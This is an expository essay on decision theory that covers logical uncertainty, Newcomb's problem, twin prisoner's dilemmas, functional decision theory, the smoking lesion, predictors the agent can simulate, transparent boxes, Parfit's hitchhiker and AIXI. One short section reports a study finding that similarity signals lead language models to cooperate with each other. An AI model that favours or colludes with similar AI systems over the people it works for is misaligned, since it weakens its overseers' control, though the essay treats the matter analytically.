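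You inspected everything physical, but you still do not know the product, even though it follows from things you do know. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that you have not carried out. Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown product to the causal graph, with an arrow to each display. Because you have not observed this node, the displays can now be correlated without violating the rule. The number on Mars is evidence about the product, and the product determines what you should expect on Venus. Once you do the multiplication, the correlation disappears, and any remaining uncertainty, such as uncertainty about stray radiation, is independent for the two machines.

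The same graph can also represent unreliable calculators. If two of them show 56,088 and a third shows 56,086, most people conclude that the third is wrong. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes this as evidence passing from three imperfect readings up to the ideal result.

Yudkowsky treats the product as having a probability, though some statisticians would object that it has none because it is a fixed number. He replies that a die roll in a sealed envelope is fixed too. He imagines someone who must choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which carries about a 94% chance of being shot. A sensible person takes the first gamble, and so treats the product as much less than 94% likely to be 669,186. Yudkowsky does not explain how to assign such probabilities in general, but the calculator argument depends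 only on people having them.

### Predictors and copies

The same argument supports the shared node in Yudkowsky's graph of Newcomb's problem. An agent that has read its own source code and the predictor's, but does not yet know what agent() returns, is like someone who has inspected both calculators. No physical fact left for it to inspect explains the correlation between its act and the forecast. The same is true of the correlation between its act and that of an exact copy with the same input.

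An imperfect copy can make mistakes in the right computation or carry out a slightly different one. A faulty calculator that shows 56,211 may have correctly multiplied 123 by 457. Yudkowsky thought a principled treatment of unreliable calculators might represent uncertainty about which computation each one performs. An agent facing an imperfect copy would then assign some probability to the copy being a run of agent() and the rest to it being something else.

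### How much correlation is enough

The evidential formula makes it easy to calculate when such a correlation is strong enough to change the choice. Let p be the probability that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right, whichever act the agent chooses:

EDT(one box) = 1,000,000p

EDT(both boxes) = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. At 50.1%, the figures are $501,000 and $500,000. The threshold is low because the transparent box holds only $1,000. If it held $900,000, the predictor would have to be more than 95% accurate for taking one box to be better.

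A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes, and a predictor always forecasts that they will. It is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so one-boxing gains nothing. If a is the predictor's accuracy for people who take one box and b its accuracy for people who take both, one-boxing raises the probability of the million by a + b − 1. This increase must exceed 0.001 for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. For the predictor above, a is 0 and b is 1, so the increase is zero.

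For the twins, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let m be the probability that the copy does the same as the agent:

EDT(cooperate) = 3m

EDT(defect) = m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperation is better when m is more than 5/7, or about 71%. An agent should therefore cooperate with a copy that chooses differently a quarter of the time, since cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting is worth 2. If the copy chooses differently a third of the time, defecting is better, since it is worth 2.33 and cooperating is worth 2. With the million-dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the twins, the threshold falls to 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

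The threshold takes a different form if the other player may not be a copy at all. Let c be the probability that it runs agent(). How large c must be depends on what the player does otherwise:

| If it does not run agent(), the other player | Cooperate if c is more than |
|---|---|
| always defects | 1/3 |
| tosses a fair coin | 3/7 |
| always cooperates | 1/2 |

The agent needs less confidence that it faces a copy when the alternative is a player who always defects, because defecting against such a player gains only 1.

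### Evidence, causes and shared computation

Causal decision theorists accept that an agent's choice is good evidence about the forecast, and that a bystander should bet accordingly, but they deny that this is a reason to choose one act over another. Yudkowsky illustrates their argument by supposing that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend can see inside. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that the agent would be $1,000 richer taking both boxes. Similarly, defecting gets a twin 5 instead of 3 if the other twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) follows Nozick in presenting both this argument and the one for taking a single box as seemingly valid.

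People who take one box nevertheless end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone could reward any rule. A predictor might give money only to agents who always take the alphabetically first option, and nobody would adopt that rule in general. But they think Newcomb's predictor is different because it pays for the act it expects, however the agent arrives at it. A causal theorist can answer that the money still depends on what is already in a box, which the agent does not control.

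Under evidential decision theory, an agent counts every correlation with its choice that remains after it has taken account of what it knows. Yudkowsky and Soares count only some of these correlations in functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. Under their theory, the agent chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best results. To evaluate each possible output, the agent imagines changing everything that depends on that output and holding everything else fixed.

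This relation is called subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, even if they have no common cause. For example, humans and aliens who never met could build calculators that both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Causal dependence is a special case. A clerk who writes down what a calculator in Paris shows would write something else if the calculator showed something else. But if the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

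A predictor with a model of the agent meets this condition, so a functional agent calculates the same expected payoffs, $990,000 and $11,000, as an evidential one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) applies functional decision theory to the man whose death depends on a forecast. With the payoffs used earlier, he should stay in Damascus under this theory, as under evidential decision theory. He never reasons that Death is probably in the other city, because he does not hold the forecast fixed when he compares his options.

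### A graph that includes the decision

For about thirty years Spohn favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he then came to believe that a causal decision theorist should take one. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) explains why with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the money does not depend on whether you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you cannot intend to.

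The usual graph of this problem shows the drinking, the scanner's reading and their results, but leaves out the decision. Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision state, which consists of the beliefs, desires and intention that lead to the act. If you decide before midnight, this state causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink therefore brings you $10,000 by ordinary causation, though you will also be ill for a few hours. A rational person makes that decision and carries it out without reconsidering.

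Spohn draws the same graph for Newcomb's problem, with arrows from the decision state to the forecast and to the act. A decision to take one box causes the predictor to fill that box. Removing the decision state, so that the graph shows only acts and outside events, leaves an arrow from the act to the earlier forecast. This arrow remains because the smaller graph omits the common cause of the act and the forecast. Spohn does not mean that the act changes the past.

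Eells had already drawn a graph that included the decision, but in it an earlier common cause influenced the forecast directly and the act only through the decision state. That state screens off the forecast from the act, so an agent that knows its own decision state should take both boxes. Spohn gets the opposite result because in his graph the forecast depends on the decision itself.

This requires the agent to have decided before the predictor makes its forecast, although most people who hear the story imagine deciding in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational person may have been committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating, just as most people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. The requirement also limits how his account can handle the twins.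 One twin's decision state has no effect on the other's act, so they would have to be committed before the copying. Unlike Spohn's graph, which contains only ordinary causes, Yudkowsky's includes a node for the unknown output of a computation. This node needs no early commitment, but using it in a decision means supposing that the computation returns something it does not return.

In 2003 Spohn had proposed a solution concept for games between correlated players, which he called a dependency equilibrium. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her act while the others' acts stay fixed. A dependency equilibrium is instead a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts. Each act that a player might take must have the highest expected utility for her, conditional on her taking it. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this distribution qualifies:

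| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Defect | 2/14 | 5/14 |

The players match with probability 5/7 whichever act either one chooses, so both acts have an expected payoff of 15/7 and neither player has a reason to prefer one. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. So is mutual cooperation, because the definition allows distributions in which a player who defected would almost certainly find that the other had defected too. For acts with probability zero, the definition uses the limit of distributions that give them a small positive probability. The concept shows that cooperation can be stable between correlated players. However, it assumes the correlation and does not select one equilibrium from the many that a game may have.

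### The smoking lesion

Evidential decision theory has difficulty with correlations that come from an ordinary common cause. Skyrms devised a problem in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000.

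Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth 108,000 + 1,000 = 109,000 and not smoking is worth 892,000. The formula therefore recommends that the agent give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that it has the lesion, even though its choice does not affect whether it has the lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. Functional decision theory does too, because the lesion does not cause cancer through any model of the agent's choice.

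The payoffs in the smoking problem have the same structure as in Newcomb's problem, and Nozick challenged people who take one box to name a relevant difference. Yudkowsky answers by offering a causal agent a binding commitment in each problem. The agent would gladly commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not prevent cancer. The problems do differ in this way, but a causal theorist can explain the difference without changing her mind, because only the early commitment, not the later choice, influences the forecast.

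Defenders of evidential decision theory have a different reply, the tickle defence, which Eells developed. The lesion affects the choice by making people want to smoke. Once an agent notices this desire, the "tickle", smoking gives it no further evidence that it has the lesion. Suppose that among people who crave cigarettes, 90% have the lesion whether or not they smoke. An agent with the craving then has an 89.2% chance of cancer either way. Smoking is worth 109,000 and not smoking 108,000, so the evidential agent smokes.

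If a predictor works only from what people want and believe, the same defence leads an evidential agent to take both boxes, as Jeffrey and Eells hoped. The calculator example suggests why the agent need not take both boxes if the predictor runs its code. Knowing your desires is like inspecting a calculator before it starts. This knowledge screens off a lesion, which influenced you only through those desires, but not another run of the same computation, because you can know everything that goes into a computation and still not know the result. An evidential agent that knows all its own desires can therefore smoke and still take one box when the predictor runs its code.

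The defence depends on self-knowledge, because if the lesion changed an agent's choices by a route the agent could not detect, its choice might still be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky excludes agents that cannot observe their own utility functions from his theory as he has formulated it. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend the evidential view by arguing that any medical case in which it actually recommended the wrong choice would have to be highly unusual.

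Spohn adds a variant in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. His graph of this variant has the same shape as his graph of Newcomb's problem, and he concludes that a rational person would neither have the desire nor smoke. This seems right if people can choose their desires, but someone who finds she already has the desire gains nothing by resisting it.

### What makes two computations the same

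Functional decision theory gives different advice about a predictor and a lesion only if there is a fact about which systems compute the agent's decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill disputes that there is such a fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It could be computing the negative of each answer, or the same answer as ours in a notation where the minus sign means "positive", and nothing in the machine determines which. If that depends on how people use the symbols, then whether two agents run the same procedure also depends on how people use symbols, and MacAskill thinks a rational choice should not depend on this.

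He also objects that the theory's recommendations change abruptly and implausibly. A predictor might have no model of the agent and rely on a statistical fact, such as how people of the agent's nationality usually choose. A functional agent then takes both boxes. If the predictor gradually replaces its statistics with a detailed simulation while its accuracy stays the same, the recommended act must change at some point, although nothing the agent can gain or lose seems to have changed.

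The jump is less troubling if dependence comes in degrees. Every decision rule has thresholds, and the values can change smoothly across them, as they do when the probability c of facing a copy rises past 3/7. But functional decision theorists would need to measure how much of a predictor's accuracy comes from the agent's procedure, and they have no way to do that.

Under Yudkowsky's definition, which avoids the problem of the minus sign, one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets us infer something new about the output of the first. Anyone who knows both calculators can infer one display from the other, whatever the minus sign means. Drescher quotes this definition in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) and argues that it is too broad. If a trustworthy source tells you that your answer to some question will match a certain distant digit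 of pi, you can infer the digit from a supposed answer, but you do not control pi.

Yudkowsky accepted that this part of his theory was unfinished and gave a similar example. A reliable being tells you that you and Agent X make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. X may be a copy of you or a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If X is the paper, the statement is true only because you will defect, and cooperating would not change what is written. He proposed that X depends on your choice only if the correlation arises without anyone having already computed that choice. Under this proposal, you should treat two programs as one if you read both and prove that they return the same output, but not if you know they match because someone ran both and compared the results.

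He admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc. Drescher doubted that proof and observation could be kept separate, because someone who reads a theorem off the screen of a proof program has learned it by observing a machine. A reader rejected the rule altogether, arguing that if the statement is certain, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, so the agent should cooperate whatever the reason for the match. This is the evidential view, and it runs into difficulty if X really is a piece of paper, because an agent that cooperates has then shown that the source was wrong and gets nothing.

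Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* raises a further problem. When an agent imagines its procedure returning a different act in one decision problem, it is unclear whether the procedure's output in a different problem should change too. If it may, the agent could choose an act because of what some other act would gain in the other problem. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which suggests treating each input separately. But then two otherwise identical agents who see walls of different colours run different computations, though their choices may be almost perfectly correlated.

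Schwarz also objects that an agent cannot suppose a mathematical falsehood and keep coherent probabilities, because it remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. This is true, but it applies to all logical uncertainty. Someone who gives 669,168 a probability of 50% also assigns a positive probability to something the axioms rule out. Schwarz suggests instead supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the different one instead, which brings back the original problem.

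Schwarz's strongest example involves a man deciding whether to have a child. He knows that a child would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it advises him to have one. An agent in his position who used causal decision theory would not have a child and would have a better life.

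One commenter replied that if every ancestor reasons this way and matches his son exactly, the story involves an infinite regress and cannot happen. Schwarz answered that he meant only a probable link between father and son, which is possible. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a winning agent would have the child. That is hard to believe when the man already knows he exists. Evidential decision theory does not advise him to have the child, because nothing he does now could be evidence that he was never born.

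Schwarz doubts that cooperation between twins needs a new theory. If each twin cared about the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating would be worth 6 to her if the other cooperated and 5 if the other defected, while defecting would be worth 5 and 2. A causal agent would therefore cooperate whatever the other did. This is good advice for someone designing agents that have to live together, but it does not answer the original question of what two players should do if they care only about themselves.

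### Measuring similarity between language models

Designers of artificial agents can measure how similar two agents are without deciding what makes two computations the same. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including whether exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time.

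A high rate of agreement does not by itself justify cooperation under any of these theories. Two models may agree because both learned the popular answer, just as the lazy predictor is nearly always right about people who nearly always take both boxes. The 5/7 threshold applies to the probability that the other model matches the first model's choice in this case, whether the first model cooperates or defects. Two models that defect in every recorded game agree perfectly, but their record contains no evidence about what either would do if the other cooperated.

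## Predictors the agent can see through or has already observed

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that the agent may know the predictor's accuracy and something of its method, but not its forecast. This condition fails if the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast, or if both boxes are made of glass. The contents of the second box then look settled, and the $1,000 in the other box looks like free money.

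### A predictor weaker than the agent

In April 2010 Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which he distilled from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others had discussed. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent can simulate the predictor in full. It reasons as follows:

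1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability one, and it keeps that probability whichever act the agent supposes. The agent therefore treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed.
3. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent reasons like this, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

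The forecast is correct and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to finish the first step might have got the million.

Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) restates this in terms of proofs. The agent compares its options by proof, as in Slepnev's 2010 post, and can search up to some great length. The predictor can check only much shorter proofs, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. Let X be the amount in the opaque box. The predictor knows that the agent will work out X, and so will prove that one box yields X and both yield X + 1,000. To take one box, the agent would also need a proof that one box yields more than X + 1,000, which would contradict the proof that it yields X. The axiom rules out such a contradiction, so the predictor concludes that the agent will take both.

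One reader objected that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the result depends on which side has the stronger axioms. Suppose the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the predictor searches PA's proofs with no limit on length. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and any finished run of a program can be turned into a PA proof of its result, so ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It takes one box, and the predictor finds the PA proof that it does so and fills the box.

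Now suppose they swap systems. The agent searches for proofs in PA with no length limit, and the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can prove in PA whatever the predictor forecasts by tracing the predictor's run, so it takes both boxes. The predictor proves this in ZFC and leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* reaches the same two results for agents with oracles.

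A commenter pointed out that the losing agent's system cannot prove the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. He still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 and does not prove that it yields a million.

### Nesov's remedy

Nesov proposed in 2012 that the agent should avoid learning the forecast until it has chosen. His remedy also changes the predictor:

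1. The predictor uses what power it has to look for a proof that the agent takes one box. It fills the box if it finds one, and otherwise leaves it empty.
2. The agent searches for proofs for M steps. If it proves in that time that the predictor fills the box, it takes both boxes. This is the diagonal step, aimed at the predictor's forecast instead of the agent's own choice.
3. Taking both boxes would then make the predictor's proof false. So if both proof systems are sound, the agent does not learn within M steps that the box is full.
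4. The agent may still prove that the predictor fills the box if the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty if the agent takes both. It acts on these proofs and takes one box.
5. Because the agent decides so early, the weak predictor may be able to prove what it will do.

Dai objected to the third step. If the predictor fills the box, its run can be written out as a proof, with length proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks every proof up to that length must find this one, and would then take both boxes. Dai did not see how the diagonal step could prevent the agent from finding the proof without also preventing the predictor from filling the box.

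Nesov answered that the agent does not search that far. M is very small compared with what the agent could do. Although the agent is more powerful than the predictor, it in effect thinks for less time, and it chooses before it could have simulated the predictor.

This answers Dai's objection, but M must be large enough for the agent to find the two proofs in the fourth step and small enough for the weak predictor to follow what the agent does. Nesov did not prove that any M meets both requirements. He listed as open problems formalising the argument and proving that the agent takes one box and that the predictor foresees it.

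The fourth step looks the hardest to establish. The agent has to prove "if I take one box, the predictor will find a proof that I do" without running the predictor. The agent with ZFC could do this easily because its predictor had no limit on its search. When the predictor has a limit, the agent must also know that its own reasoning will be short enough to fit within that limit.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way. Nesov replied that he was not offering a complete decision procedure. He suggested that the agent might avoid learning all sorts of facts outright, as long as it could still work out how they depended on its choice.

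### Conditional predictability

An event is conditionally predictable for an agent if the agent can infer the event from an assumed choice but cannot infer the choice itself. In Nesov's remedy, the agent can infer that the box is full if it assumes that it takes one box, although it does not know how many boxes it will take. He suggests that controlling an event may mean being able to predict it in this way.

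The twins in the prisoner's dilemma need the same combination. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent's comparison depends on what it has proved about its twin:

| What the agent has proved | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The twin cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| The twin defects | 0 | 1 |
| The twin does whatever the agent does | 3 | 1 |

Only the last result favours cooperation. An agent that knew nothing about how its twin would respond could not compare the acts in this way, so making everything unpredictable would hurt both players.

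Proving what it will do can harm an agent in two ways. First, from "I cooperate" and "my twin does whatever I do", it can infer that the twin cooperates, and defecting then appears to yield 5. Second, the proof that it will cooperate makes spurious proofs about defecting possible. An agent that wants to cooperate therefore needs to know how the twin's act depends on its own while it still doesn't know which act it will choose.

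### Two glass boxes

Drescher also devised a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing both boxes full. As a program, with the agent's view of the second box as its input:

```
def world():
    full = agent("full") == 1
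    act = agent("full" if full else "empty")
    return (1000000 if full else 0) + (1000 if act == 2 else 0)
```

If the predictor never errs, an agent that sees a full box has conclusive evidence that it will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, how confident the agent should be depends on what it thought before. An agent that thought it had a 50% chance of taking one box if it saw a full one should raise this to 99% once it sees the money. An agent that thought the chance was 1% should raise it only to 50%.

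In the standard problem, the forecast is equally likely to be right whichever act the agent chooses. An agent that sees the million knows that the forecast is right if it takes one box and wrong if it takes both. Its choice is no longer evidence about the money, only about whether the predictor made a mistake.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Evidential decision theory here recommends the same, because the second box is full either way. (If the predictor is infallible, the evidential formula is undefined for taking both, because that choice has probability zero.) The predictor can foresee this reasoning, so agents that follow either theory nearly always find the second box empty.

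Functional decision theory recommends one box, even to an agent that is looking at the million. The agent asks which output would be best for the input "full", without taking for granted that it receives that input. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. Its two possible outputs for a full box are worth:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

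both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents would both commit to taking one box if someone warned them early enough. An evidential agent should even be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, if the predictor takes the blindfold into account, because when it can't see the boxes it takes one and expects $990,000. They think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something.

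Schwarz still thinks that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since this guarantees $1,000 more. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis defends two-boxing in the ordinary problem and calls irrationality "richly pre-rewarded", because the predictor places the money before anyone acts. Both sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether an agent that can see the million dollars should still give weight to the case in which the box is empty.

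### Perhaps the money is not there

A causal agent may have its own reason to take one box if the predictor works by simulation. The simulated agent also seems to see a million, so the agent cannot tell from seeing the money whether it is real or simulated. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that both causal and evidential agents should then take one box. Doing so costs the agent $1,000 if it is real, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box if it is simulated. This is worthwhile if the agent thinks there is at least about a 0.1% chance that it is simulated, and the post puts that chance at two thirds in one version of the problem.

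Neal makes a similar argument about the standard problem. He thinks that only a simulation of someone's thoughts could predict their choice almost perfectly, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would be a conscious person who could not tell that they were not the original. Causal decision theory would then recommend taking one box. For the less accurate predictors that people could build today, he recommends taking both boxes.

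This removes the conflict between the theories only if the predictor simulates an agent who could wonder whether the box is real, which a weak predictor that reasons about the agent in general terms doesn't do. The simulated agent must also care about money that someone else will receive.

### Acting against the evidence

Taking both boxes seems impossible when the agent can see the million that an infallible predictor has left, and some people conclude that asking whether to do it is meaningless. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* says that the problem "throws a type error", because taking both boxes should not count as an available act.

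The program suggests otherwise. The call agent("full") is an ordinary computation that returns 1 or 2, and world() makes this call whether or not the box will be full. If it returns 2, the agent never sees the million, but it is still true that the agent would take both boxes if it did. One proposal for analysing such problems is to have the agent forget whatever makes an option inconsistent. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* concludes that this is not the best way to analyse the glass boxes, since the agent would have to forget that it had seen the money.

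What an agent would do in an impossible situation can matter. Suppose a cook serves only dishes he correctly forecasts his guest will eat. A guest who sees a plate of pudding can infer that she will eat it. If she eats whatever she is served because of this inference, the cook can serve her anything, but he never serves pudding if she would refuse it despite the inference.

Nate Soares defends a general version of this idea in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. Only one of a deterministic agent's options is consistent with the facts, and Soares thinks the purpose of a decision procedure is to make the bad outcomes the inconsistent ones. A predictor doesn't know in advance which situations are inconsistent, so it has to imagine the agent in all of them.

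His main example is a letter from an honest blackmailer who is never wrong. A woman has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites, so she should pay according to evidential decision theory.

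Suppose one house in ten has termites. People who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000. Paying doesn't affect the termites, only which people get letters. To decide whether to write to a woman whose house is sound, the blackmailer has to imagine her reading the letter. If she would refuse, he cannot send it. Soares says of such refusals that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that she never actually refuses the letter because the fact that she would refuse keeps it from being sent.

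The correspondent replied that refusing is the best strategy beforehand, but that someone who has received the letter should pay. Soares denied that the recipient should pay, because paying does not remove termites. He is right about the letter, and causal decision theory also advises refusing. But this does not settle whether to take one or both of the glass boxes, where taking both makes the agent $1,000 richer, given what it sees.

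Demski traces the remaining disagreement to what people want from a decision theory. Some want advice for an agent that is already looking at the boxes, while others want to know which decision procedure to build. He prefers to define a decision problem as a world into which one can insert any decision procedure and calculate the result. The glass-box problem fits this definition, but the smoking lesion does not, because its statistics describe people who do not all follow causal decision theory. A causal agent that knows it would smoke cannot believe that those statistics apply to agents like itself.

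Demski acknowledges the drawback that an agent needs earlier probabilities, from before it looked, to weigh cases it can now see did not happen, while causal and evidential agents can use just their present beliefs. His definition is a good way to compare agent designs, but someone who can already see the million dollars may reasonably want advice on what to do instead.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

People often have the opposite intuition about a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the hitchhiker, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

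Once a causal agent reaches the city, it has nothing to gain by paying. An evidential agent in the city already knows that it is safe, so by paying it would learn only that it is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind. A functional agent would pay, so it usually survives.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the glass boxes. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the million, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. If the driver predicts payment with 99% accuracy, then compared with dying, being someone who pays is worth $989,010 on average, and being someone who doesn't is worth $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 lower than its counterpart for the boxes. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that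 imagining someone dying or betraying a rescuer may explain the difference. However, if the hitchhiker cares about keeping her word, she gains something by paying that she wouldn't gain by leaving money in a box, so a causal agent may pay too.

In the desert, the hitchhiker cannot yet pay and can only predict whether she will. Even Levi allows this kind of prediction, because the choice comes later. The driver's lie detector responds to her prediction rather than to the payment, so a hitchhiker who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get the ride and keep her money. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that the agents know what they would do in the city. Under that assumption, she cannot improve her chance of rescue just by changing her prediction, because the new prediction would be inaccurate. A causal agent would bind herself to pay if she could, since doing so would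 cause the rescue.

Once she is in the city, she still has to choose whether to pay for a rescue that has already happened. The rescue is good evidence that she will pay, but if she waits to see whether the driver was right, she is like White's friend who predicts that he will gamble away his money.

Soares compares such choices to keeping a New Year's resolution. Someone on a diet might hope to break it today and have her future selves keep it, but her future selves reason much as she does, so he treats them as her twins in a prisoner's dilemma. He also says that a causal agent should commit now to acting like a functional agent in every problem that begins later. This would save a hitchhiker who made the commitment before she met the driver, but it would give her no reason to pay if she first heard the argument in the city. Soares has extended his own commitment to problems that began in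 the past, which causal decision theory does not support.

### Forecasts that the agent can defy

Drescher's predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Suppose instead that the predictor must forecast what the agent will actually do, and reveals the forecast by filling the box or leaving it empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* names the four possible policies, which differ in which forecasts can be correct:

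| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | one box |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | both boxes |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | either |
| Rebel | takes both | takes one | none |

A correct forecast here is a fixed point. The conformist has two, so the predictor can choose between them. Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful predictor can control an agent by choosing which of several consistent forecasts to reveal. If this predictor wants to keep its million, it leaves the box empty, and the conformist then acts as predicted.

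No forecast is correct for the rebel, or in any decision problem where the agent learns the forecast in time to act on it and would falsify whichever forecast it learned.

Under Drescher's original rule, even the rebel is predictable. The predictor correctly forecasts that the rebel would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves the second box empty. The rebel then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

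Two agents can also defy each other's predictions. In matching pennies, each player puts down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The players cannot both correctly predict the other's move and respond to it, because the loser would have chosen the other side of the coin. They can both assign accurate probabilities, however, if each is equally likely to show heads or tails. MIRI refers to a proof that suitable probabilities always exist for agents that reason about each other using a particular kind of randomised oracle.

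A rebel, an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted, can learn the prediction without transparent boxes if it has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Nesov's predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take just that box. It cannot soundly prove this about an agent that would take both boxes if the opaque one were full, so it leaves that box empty, which counts as predicting two-boxing. The rebel works this out and takes only the empty box, which makes the prediction wrong but gives up the $1,000 in the other box.

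## Agents that learn a model of themselves

An agent can assign probabilities to its own actions and estimate them from experience, as players in matching pennies do with each other's moves. Unlike the agents of Slepnev and Nesov, which search for proofs about their own source code, such an agent starts with a list of hypotheses and learns which ones fit. This works only if the list includes a correct description of an agent that learns from that same list.

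### A learner missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the standard theoretical ideal of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's acts and return percepts, which are observations and rewards. A program whose shortest description takes K bits starts with a weight of 2^−K. AIXI updates the weights as percepts arrive and takes the act with the highest expected reward over the whole future, with later rewards discounted.

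Ray Solomonoff had already used weights of this kind for pure prediction, where they bound the expected total error. If the true program has a starting weight of 1/1,024, for example, the expected total error is at most log₂(1,024), or 10 bits, even if the predictions continue forever.

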